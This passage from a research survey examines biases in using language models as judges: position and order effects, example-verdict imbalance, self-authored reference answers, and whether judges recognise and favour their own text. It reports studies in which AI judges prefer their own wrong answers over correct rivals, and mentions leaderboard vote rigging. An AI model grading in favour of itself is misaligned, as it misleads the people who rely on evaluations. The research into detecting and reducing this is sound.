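This effect can be large. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, position decided 72% of the pairs, compared with an average of 26% in the results that Żatuchin used for comparison. Żatuchin reports that order alone lowered Llama's share for its own text to 0.63 from 0.83, which appears to be the average share in the comparison results. With these numbers, the formula gives a *c* of about 0.96 for Llama's own text and 0.94 for the comparison results, so two nearly identical preferences produced observed shares 20 points apart. Judging by the raw figures, Llama would seem to dislike its own writing.

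Mixtral 8x22B had the opposite result. Its share for its own text was 12 points higher than in the comparison results, but the gap nearly disappeared when Żatuchin removed the pairs that position had decided. Across the four sets of results that allow this comparison, position decided 42% of the pairs containing the judge's own text and 41% of the others. Order therefore didn't systematically help or hurt a judge's own text, and Żatuchin found no detectable own-model preference in the full data. But four sets of results from models released by 2024 are limited evidence. Żatuchin also declares a competing interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

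Removing the pairs that position decided has a drawback. The remaining pairs are those in which the judge had a clear favourite, so they can overstate its preference. Żatuchin recommends recording the order of every trial and modelling its effect instead. *DIAL* (2026) takes this approach with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into quality estimates. In its simplest form with a term for order, the model is

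log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B ± *p*

where *p* is the advantage of coming first, added when A comes first and subtracted when B does. Suppose a judge would choose A 70% of the time if order had no effect. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, averaging both orders gives A 69%, which is close to the truth. If it picks the first of two equal answers 92% of the time, the average falls to 57%. Fitting the model can recover the original 70%, but only if the data contain both orders. If A always comes first, no calculation can separate A's quality from the advantage of its slot.

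Ansari and colleagues adjusted for each answer's place in the list and found that judges still ranked their own medical answers too highly, so position doesn't explain all self-preference.

### Answer identifiers and score options

A judge may also favour the identifier attached to a slot, as Claude-v1 seemed to do with the name "Assistant A". Swapping the answers while leaving the identifiers in place balances the effects of the identifier and the slot, but it can't show which of them the judge favours. To find that out, a researcher has to vary the two independently.

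Removing identifiers does not reliably reduce order bias. *Hearing the Order* (2025) tested this on models that answer multiple-choice questions about audio. Removing the letters A to D lowered accuracy on one test from 65.27% to 58.19% for Phi-4-multimodal and from 73.96% to 69.02% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Measured order bias rose slightly for Phi-4 and fell slightly for Qwen. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, so the result may not apply to judges.

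The order of items in a prompt can affect a judge's score even when the prompt contains only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges are sensitive to the order of the possible scores in a rubric (a written guide to what each score means) and to the order of the criteria when a prompt lists several. It corrects for this by putting every option in each position equally often and averaging the results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order of the scores and the symbols used for them had modest effects on most judges, but changing the score attached to a reference answer had a substantial effect. If every author's answers go through the same prompt, these effects mostly make the judge harsher or more lenient towards everyone. They become a problem for comparisons between authors when the prompt differs between them.

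### Example verdicts in the judge's prompt

Evaluators often show a judge a few worked examples before asking for its verdict, which is called few-shot prompting. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in those examples affects the judge's next verdict. A small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether a video model's answers to questions from two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, matched the reference answers. The study kept 200 answers per dataset fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt. Two people also labelled the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

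| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "yes", 3 "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (different examples) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 "yes", 1 "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When the prompt had more "yes" examples than "no" examples, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate. An equal surplus of "no" examples did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the judge with more "yes" examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

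Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so "yes" examples strengthen that tendency while "no" examples only offset it. They did not measure this tendency directly, and with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human consensus in three of four cases. The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin, because both high figures came from the same four examples, which covered a different mix of question types from the other sets. The judge's accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types, so the mix probably doesn't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, but repeating the test with several "yes"-heavy sets would show whether the asymmetry holds.

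A surplus of "yes" examples does not necessarily favour one author. On NExT-QA, it raised the grader's acceptance rate from about 65% to 94% for correct answers and from about 42% to 76% for incorrect ones. If the grader used the same prompt for every model, each would gain roughly 30 points, and models that make more mistakes would gain slightly more. The ranking would probably stay the same, but the scores would be far too high. A model gains an unfair advantage if only its answers are graded with a "yes"-heavy prompt, which could happen when an evaluator revises the examples and then adds a new model to an old leaderboard.

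Ahmad and colleagues note that evaluators tend to choose examples of good answers, or take them from a strong system's output, so most of the examples carry a "yes". If all the accepted examples come from one model, a judge might also learn to associate that model's style with acceptance, though Ahmad and colleagues did not test this. Balancing the verdicts would not prevent it unless the evaluator also balanced the models that wrote the examples within each verdict.

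Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts in the prompt's examples and averaging over at least four draws of examples. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53.06% to 71.20% across five draws. The video model also received the example, so some of that variation may not come from the judge. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, automatically balances the verdicts in its examples and shuffles the answer options.

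### Reference answers from a related model

A reference answer can raise the score of the model that wrote it even when no language model does the grading. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scored answers in Khmer with a program that rewards required keywords and short sequences of characters that also occur in a pool of reference answers. Nine models wrote the pool. The researchers drew ten references from each of four model families, then replaced one family's references with those of an outside family. The score of the model whose references they had removed fell by about 0.03 to 0.05, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. As a control, they replaced a different family's references instead, and the same model's score changed by less than 0.01.

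The program does not consider who wrote an answer, so the advantage must come from overlap between a model's answers and its own references. Models that had written no references also did worse when references from their family were removed, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Including a model's own references raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight ranks in a table of 19 models. Loem and colleagues therefore score each model without its own references, but they keep those written by related models, so some family advantage may remain.

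An answer key can also pass on its author's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a key for 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. When the same model takes the test, it repeats 8 of those mistakes and gets credit for them, while a rival that answers those 10 questions correctly loses 10 points.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage for seven models. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared the result on a benchmark that the model had written with the result on a human-written one. Models gained 0.103 on average in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

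| What the tested model supplied | Gain, mathematics | Gain, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The questions, with another model's wording and key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| A rewording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% and 80% of the three gains combined. These percentages are approximate because the parts add up to more than the total gain, but the model's wording clearly mattered much less than its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues reduced the advantage to nearly zero by having several models check the keys and reword one another's questions, and by giving less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest.

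An LLM judge can make the same kind of error when it uses its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) recommends this method only for judges that are accurate in the subject, because a judge that is confident in a wrong answer will mark down correct answers that differ from it. Supplying a better reference does not always fix this. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges both strong and weak often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. If a judge ignores the reference because of a mistaken belief, it will probably also accept its own wrong answer to that question, since the answer comes from the same belief.

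Several studies found little effect from changing who wrote the test material. *RAGalyst* (2025) had three models each write 500 questions and answers, and reports minimal evidence of bias from the choice of writer. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) replaced references based on people's posted solutions with versions that a language model had extracted. The ranking stayed the same, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points. The judge could also see the full accepted solution, which made up for most of the poor references.

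*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared models' accuracy on tests written by their own family with the accuracy of all other models on the same tests. The differences were −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude, which the researchers treat as close to zero. But these differences also reflect each family's general ability, so a weak family could gain from its own tests and still score below the other models. Comparing each model with its own results on human-written tests, as Yuan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

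### Rubrics from a related model

A rubric written by a model could favour that model's answers by rewarding what they usually include, such as a safety warning or a list of alternatives. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, gives some reason to suspect this. It cites work by Siro and colleagues showing that each model's rubrics are consistent with one another but differ considerably from other models' rubrics. In another study the survey describes, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs.

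Neither result shows that a rubric favours answers from the model that wrote it, and no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. To test it, two models could each write a rubric and a set of answers, and an unrelated judge could grade both sets with both rubrics. If each model's answers compared better with the other model's under its own rubric than under its rival's, the rubrics would be favouring the models that wrote them. Self-preference does not require a rubric, however. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric from their medical evaluation, the judges' preference for their own answers did not weaken.

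## Tests of whether the text gives its author away

Even if an evaluator deletes every label and puts every answer in the same place in the same prompt, an answer's wording may still identify the model that wrote it. This affects the grade only if the text contains enough identifying information, the judge can detect it, and the judge grades differently as a result. Each condition needs a separate test, because the judge may miss identifying information in the text or recognise the author without changing the grade.

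### Training a classifier to name the author

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. To measure how identifiable a group of models is, researchers send them all the same prompts, so that the classifier can't use topic to identify the author. They train the classifier on some of the answers, labelled by author, and test it on answers it has not seen. If the models' answers were indistinguishable, the classifier could only guess, and with five equally common authors it would be right 20% of the time.

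Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, using 10,000 answers per model, and tested it on the rest. It was correct 97.1% of the time.

Models from one family are harder to tell apart. The classifier's accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, against 25% for guessing, and between 63.1% and 85.5% when it compared only two sizes. A blinded answer may therefore be easier to trace to a family than to an exact model, but identifying the family is enough to matter if a judge favours models from its own family.

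The classifier learned habits that carry over from one set of prompts to another. Sun and colleagues trained it on four smaller models' answers to one collection of prompts and tested it on their answers to another, and accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. Asking these models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

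To find out which features identify the author, the researchers altered the answers of the five chat models and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
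| One-paragraph summary by another language model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Shuffling an answer's words destroys its sentences but keeps its vocabulary, which is enough to identify most authors. For example, ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing replaces much of that vocabulary but barely reduced accuracy, so the content must also identify the author. ChatGPT tended to give long explanations with background, while Claude tended to keep to the main points. Even a summary preserves some of these differences.

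Each altered version had its own classifier, so the figures measure how much information about the author survived the alteration. They don't show whether a judge who knows Claude's usual style would still recognise Claude in a paraphrase, or whether paraphrasing changes the grade.

Chae and colleagues showed with story ideas that a model's choice of content can identify it even when it writes no prose. A model can also leave a trace when it only polishes existing text. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested a classifier on abstracts of academic papers that different models had polished. The classifier was right about 80% to 90% of the time with two candidate models and about 60% with four. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier of the same type (BERT, an older language model) reached 91.5% on four models that wrote whole answers. The two studies used different texts and models, but it makes sense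 that a model is harder to identify when it edits than when it writes.

A classifier can only choose among the authors it was trained on, so high accuracy among a few candidates doesn't mean it can identify authors outside that set. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

The amount of text matters as well, and a very simple classifier shows why. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies 94 models from their replies to requests such as "Name a color", which allow only one word. It first asks each model the same question several times and counts the replies. The estimated probability that a model gives a particular reply is

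(*n* + 0.1) ÷ (*N* + 0.1 × *V*)

where *n* is how often the model gave that reply, *N* is how many replies it gave in total, and *V* is the number of different replies from all the models, plus one. The small additions keep the estimate above zero for replies that a model has never given. To identify an unknown model, the classifier adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the questions and picks the model with the highest total.

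Suppose model A answered "blue" in 7 of 8 trials and model B in 2 of 8, and *V* is 5. The estimates are 0.84 and 0.25, so a reply of "blue" is 3.4 times as likely from A as from B. That is weak evidence, but five independent replies that each favour A by the same factor make A more than 400 times as likely as B. A judge that reads one answer therefore has much less evidence of who wrote it than one that reads many answers by the same author.

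### Anonymous answers on a public leaderboard

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) measured how anonymous the answers on Chatbot Arena are, using 22 models from the site. For most of the models, a classifier could tell the model's answers from those of the others with more than 95% accuracy on the most revealing prompts, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary English prompts, a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared scored between 92.0% and 95.8%, and one that used only the length of the answer scored between 63% and 78%. Each classifier had trained on other answers to the same prompt, which made the task easier than recognising a model from its answer to a new question.

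Each of these classifiers only had to determine whether one particular model had written an answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that picks each answer's author from the full list of candidates. That is harder, because accuracy tends to fall as the number of candidates grows, as it did in *Beyond Via*.

Word counts work less well on unfamiliar questions. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) gave detectors two answers to the same question and had them pick the one written by a particular model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4). Detectors based on word counts identified the correct answer 71% to 89% of the time on questions from arena users and 63% to 80% on a standard set of instructions called Alpaca. A language model trained for the task was correct 91% to 100% of the time on the arena questions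 and 89% to 98% on Alpaca. Removing a model's favourite words would therefore still leave many clues for a better detector.

An ordinary LLM judge can identify which model wrote an answer with some success, even though it isn't trained to. When Cho and Kim gave a judge a few examples and asked which answer came from the target model, it was right 82% to 96% of the time on arena questions but only 62% to 68% of the time on Alpaca.

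### Whether a judge recognises its own text

In most evaluations the judge gets no examples of any model's writing, so it has to rely on what it learned in training to recognise its own text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can do this. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one of them the judge's own, and asked which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time against summaries by the other two models and by people. All three scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

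The judges were worse at recognizing authorship when they saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 still distinguished between authors to a useful degree, and it rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models and reached a different conclusion. The test was modelled on the security questions banks use to confirm a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself. All ten models then answered them without being told the purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or company. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

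Some models did better than chance, but others did worse, which guessing can't explain. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. The models seemed to pick whichever answer they rated higher as their own. When the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, the pattern was much the same. A strong model can therefore score well on a recognition test just because its answers are usually better.

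This explanation may also account for part of the earlier result, since GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested. It doesn't rule out recognition in particular cases. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time on a few questions, often because the answers had an unusual opening, a refusal or distinctive formatting.

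In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognize their own writing without another answer to compare it with. They collected texts from ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. Average accuracy was 82.1% for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for texts of about 500. Both scores are below the 90% a model would have got by always answering "no", since each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

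When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for the short ones and 97.7% for the long ones. In their explanations, the models associated good writing with these families. One explanation excluded GPT-5 because OpenAI had supposedly not released it yet.

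### Separating recognition from quality

The three studies used different models, texts and question formats. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, varied these conditions within one experiment. They used 21 models and four kinds of text: summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions, and code. The judges saw one or two texts at a time, placed in either a user's turn or assistant turns. For single texts, the researchers gave equal weight to a judge's accuracy on its own texts and on other models' texts, so a judge that always answered "no" scored 50%.

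To account for quality, they used each model's Elo rating, a score that Chatbot Arena calculates from human votes. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = *m* × (judge's Elo − author's Elo) + constant

with a separate constant for each judge on each kind of text. The constant estimates how often the judge would be right if the other author had the same rating as the judge. For pairs in a user's turn, the average was 60%, and *m* was 15 percentage points per 100 Elo points. A typical judge would therefore be right about 75% of the time against a model rated 100 points lower, but only 45% of the time against one rated 100 points higher. This is the pattern that Davidson and colleagues had noticed.

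The average constant for single texts was 54%, not far above guessing. Results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 72% with pairs and 62% with single texts. Qwen 3.0 80B did best with pairs, at 78%, but dropped to 51% with single texts. Testing a model only with pairs could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it only with single texts.

Some of the remaining advantage may come from quality. An Elo rating summarises votes on many kinds of questions, so a model may write better summaries than its rating suggests. If it then picks the better summary as its own, it will score above 50% without recognising its own writing. The researchers also did not control for length or correctness.

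Moving the texts into assistant turns made little difference on average. Accuracy stayed near 60% for pairs and 52% for single texts, although this test covered fewer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, rising from 54% to 69% with pairs. Better recognition therefore probably does not explain, in every model, the large effect of the assistant's turn on ratings that Khullar and colleagues measured.

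A judge that wrongly answers "did you write this?" may still have information about the author. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used a simple classifier to read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The classifier could separate the model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. Separating a model's text from a person's is easier than separating it from another model's, so this result doesn't settle whether judges have usable information about text from rival models.

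The newest models in these recognition tests date from 2025, and no published test seems to cover models released in 2026. Ansari and colleagues found recent judges that favoured their own unlabelled medical answers, but without such a test it is unclear whether those judges could also have recognised the answers as their own.

### Whether the grade depends on the author

A judge that can identify an author may not act on that knowledge. One test is to change how well the judge recognises its own text and see whether its preferences change too. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles until they recognised their own with more than 90% accuracy. The models' preference for their own summaries increased as their recognition improved, though the researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Models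 they trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so something other than recognition training can change both together.

St. Amand and colleagues made the test stricter by training judges to claim another model's text as their own. If training only made a judge more sensitive to style in general, its preference should not shift toward the text it had learned to claim. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. After ordinary training on their own text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers up to 0.76 places higher, and Qwen ranked its own up to 0.45 places higher.

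This is better evidence that a judge's preference can depend on supposed authorship. But training rewards the judge for choosing one model's style, and the judge may keep choosing that style when asked about quality instead. A third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training. None of these results shows that supposed authorship affects judges without such training.

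*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark for descriptions of emotion. In the benchmark, people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two descriptions by different models, and judges had to predict the choice. The audit tested a predictor that received only the names of the two models. It scored 65.5 on a scale where random guessing scores about 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. A language model that read the descriptions and was trained on people's choices scored 66.5, and one that also received the video and sound scored 66.8.

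The probe did well because some models' descriptions won far more often than others', with win rates from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the description from the model with the higher win rate matched the human choice in 66% of pairs. The judges did not see the models' names but could have worked them out, since a classifier that counted words and short phrases identified the right model out of seven with 99.5% accuracy.

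Similar scores don't prove that the judges relied on authorship, because two predictors can get the same score in different ways. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the 552 pairs in which people had preferred the description by the model with the worse record. A judge that assessed each description on its merits should often have agreed with them. The trained judges chose the model with the better record in 63% to 80% of these pairs. A judge not trained on the human choices did so in 64%, so the tendency doesn't come only from the benchmark's labels.

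These pairs are an imperfect test, however. Only one person chose the better answer in each pair, and some of the choices that went against a model's record were probably mistakes, in which case the judge was right to disagree. A judge could also favour the vivid or detailed writing that made a model successful without working out which model wrote it.

The researchers tried to remove the shortcut by training a text judge whose assessment of content could not correlate with length or with the author's win rate. It scored 50.5, compared with 61.3 for the same design without this restriction. This suggests that the judge had little other information to use, but the restriction would also remove any real difference in quality between the models. On this benchmark, a judge could score as well as the trained judges by using authorship alone, though the audit can't show how much of each verdict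 came from it.

### Asking the grader to guess

Clinical trials have a similar problem. A patient who notices a side effect may realise that the pill is not a placebo, even though nobody has said so. Trial researchers can check for this by asking participants which treatment they think they received and allowing "don't know" as an answer. In 2004, Bang and colleagues proposed a blinding index for such guesses:

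blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses

The same calculation works for graders. Suppose a judge reads 100 unlabelled answers and says whether model X or model Y wrote each one. It is right 60 times, wrong 25 times and says "don't know" 15 times. The index is (60 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.35. An index of 1 means the judge was right every time, 0 means it made equal numbers of right and wrong guesses, and a negative value means most guesses were wrong. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52.

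Trial researchers calculate the index separately for each treatment, and an evaluator should do the same for each author. A judge that answers "model X" every time has an index of 1 on X's answers and −1 on Y's. An evaluator who looked only at X's answers would conclude that blinding had failed completely, although the judge can't tell the models apart. The habit of answering "no" that Bai and colleagues observed would distort a yes-or-no version of the test in the same way.

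The index also assumes two possible answers. A judge that guesses at random among ten authors will be right about 10 times in 100 and wrong 90 times, so chance alone gives an index of −0.80, which could be mistaken for strong evidence.

Differences in quality can also raise the index. A judge that always picks the better answer as its own will score 0.40 if its answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, even if it recognises none of its answers. Choosing pairs of similar quality reduces this problem. The equivalent mistake in a clinical trial is to conclude that the blinding failed when patients guess "drug" because they feel better.

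A low index doesn't show that the grades are free of bias, because a judge can respond to a style even if it can't name the author. An index measured on isolated answers may also be too low for a judge that reads many answers in one conversation, since a judge that can't identify any author from a single answer may learn to do so from examples. The judge tested by Cho and Kim did this with some success. The evaluator should collect the grades before asking for guesses, because the judge could infer from the question that authorship might matter.

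## Experiments that rewrite the answer to remove style cues

Researchers can test whether an author's style affects the grade by rewriting an answer to change its form but not its content. If the grade changes, the grader was responding to the form.

To show that the judge was responding to the author, the researcher has to check two more things. First, the rewritten answer must be as good as the original, because a clumsy edit deserves a lower grade. Second, the author must be harder to identify after the edit, which the researcher can check by running a recognition test or a classifier on both versions. If the grade changes but the author is just as easy to identify, the judge may like or dislike certain wording regardless of who wrote it.

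Judges that wrote neither answer provide a baseline for the first check. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer in 70 of 100 pairs before an edit and 62 after, while unrelated judges pick that same answer in 40 pairs before and 38 after. The count fell by 8 for the judge that wrote the answer and by 2 for the unrelated judges, so about 6 of the 8 lost pairs are specific to the judge that wrote it.

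### One pair of answers, edited three ways

In this invented example, two models explain why bread goes stale, and one of them, which wrote answer Y, is also the judge. Answer X is correct, because starch hardens faster at fridge temperature.

| Version | Answer X | Answer Y (the judge's own) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Certainly! Two things make bread stale: • Starch hardens as the loaf cools. • Water moves into the crust. Overall, freeze bread and keep it out of the fridge. | Bread goes stale mainly because it dries out, so it is best kept in the fridge. |
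| Two synonyms in Y | (unchanged) | Bread goes stale chiefly because it dries out, so it is best stored in the fridge. |
| Formatting stripped | Certainly! Two things make bread stale. Starch hardens as the loaf cools. Water moves into the crust. Overall, freeze bread and keep it out of the fridge. | (unchanged) |
| Full paraphrase | Bread stales as its starch hardens and its water moves to the crust. Freeze it and avoid the fridge. | Bread stales as it dries out. Keep it in the fridge. |

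Synonym replacement changes only two of the judge's word choices. Format stripping removes bullet points but leaves words such as "Certainly" and "Overall", which Sun and colleagues found to be typical of ChatGPT. A simple program can strip the formatting by deleting bullets, headings and bold type, so this rarely changes what an answer claims, but it can make a table or a block of code unreadable.

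The full paraphrase removes the greeting, the list and most of the wording, but each answer keeps its claims and X still gives more detail. A judge that rates storing bread in the fridge as correct advice will probably still choose Y. The paraphrase also dropped the word "mainly", which made Y's claim stronger and more clearly wrong. Such small changes are easy to miss, so full paraphrase needs the most careful quality check.

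### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested synonym replacement on a large scale. As in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, they called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was objectively better and harmful if the rival answer was better.

This definition requires questions with a known answer. Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words on average. Each model picked one of four options and gave a short reason. A judge saw the passage, the question and two models' answers, and chose one of the answers. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one model had picked the correct option. They showed each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

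The five main judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped sharply on pairs in which their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, when it should have chosen it in 66%. The smaller judges tended to underrate their own answers.

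A judge can do poorly on these pairs without favouring its own answer, because it already got the question wrong as an author and may get it wrong again. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* proposes a stricter test, in which a judge must do worse when one of the answers is its own than when both come from other models. Most reported cases of self-preference did not show that pattern. Editing the answer partly avoids this problem because the question stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain a change in the verdict.

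For the edit, a model that was not among the judges, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. It avoided very common words and words that appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed as it was. The judges then chose the correct rival answer more often, and they became worse at saying which answer was their own, especially the stronger judges. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

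| Judge | Chose the correct rival answer, before → after | Identified its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The middle column covers only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose its own wrong answer in about 69% of these pairs after the edit, compared with 72% before. Swapping in two synonyms reduces harmful self-preference in these judges but leaves most of it in place.

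The edit does not seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Thirty annotators compared original and edited versions of 500 answers, with five people judging each pair, and found no difference in quality. OpenAI's o3 model, which the researchers used as another stand-in for human judgment, also found little difference. The edits affected every judge more when the edited answer was its own than when it was judging two other models. Mahbub and Feng suggest using the ratio of these two effects to choose between editing methods, since a good method should change how a judge rates its own text while barely changing how it rates other models' text.

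The evidence that the edit worked by hiding the author is weaker. Mistral's recognition score was below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it apparently claimed the rival's answer most of the time. After the edit, its score moved further from 50%, yet its verdicts improved more than any other judge's in the table. Across the five main judges, self-recognition and harmful self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. But Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim whichever answer they prefer. If these judges did the same, an edit that made them like an answer less would also make them less likely to claim it, so the drop in recognition would be a result of the change in preference. The edit might also have made a judge's own text less familiar to it, without the judge having identified the author in either version.

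Synonym replacement can also cost a judge some correct verdicts. On all pairs with exactly one correct answer, including those where the judge's own answer was right, the researchers report these changes in accuracy:

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35% |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49% |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05% |
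| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80% |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the method preserves legitimate self-preference, but this is doubtful for DeepSeek-V3. Its accuracy improved on pairs where its own answer was wrong but fell overall, so it probably began rejecting some of its own correct answers. The edit seems to have made DeepSeek-V3 less likely to choose its own answers in general, whether they were right or wrong.

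The researchers also tried a code version of the test. They took programs that Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B had written and had another model restyle them. They then discarded the 2% of restyled programs whose output had changed. The two Llama models judged them against programs by six rivals, in cases where only the rival's program was correct. These were the percentages of cases in which each judge chose the correct program:

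| Rival | Llama-3.1-70B, before → after | Llama-3.3-70B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.2 → 18.2 | 14.3 → 35.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7 → 35.3 | 22.7 → 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 → 37.2 | 39.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 33.3 → 42.9 | 66.7 → 83.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.2 → 22.2 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14.3 → 22.2 | 13.3 → 13.3 |

Restyling helped or made no difference in every row, but the samples look very small. The largest gain, against GPT-3.5, matches a rise from 5 to 12 correct verdicts out of 22. In that comparison, Llama-3.3-70B's ability to identify its own code hardly changed (13.6% before and 14.3% after), so lower self-recognition can't explain the gain.

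### Why self-preference returned after a full paraphrase

Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase only the rival's answer, so that both answers would read like the judge's writing. The judges became better at picking out their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, since if swapping in two synonyms reduces self-preference, giving both answers the same style should reduce it further.

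Mahbub and Feng attribute this to what they call shared belief. With the styles equal, the answers differ only in whether they pick the option the judge believes is right, so the judge chooses the one it agrees with. In these pairs the judge's belief is wrong, so its verdict is too.

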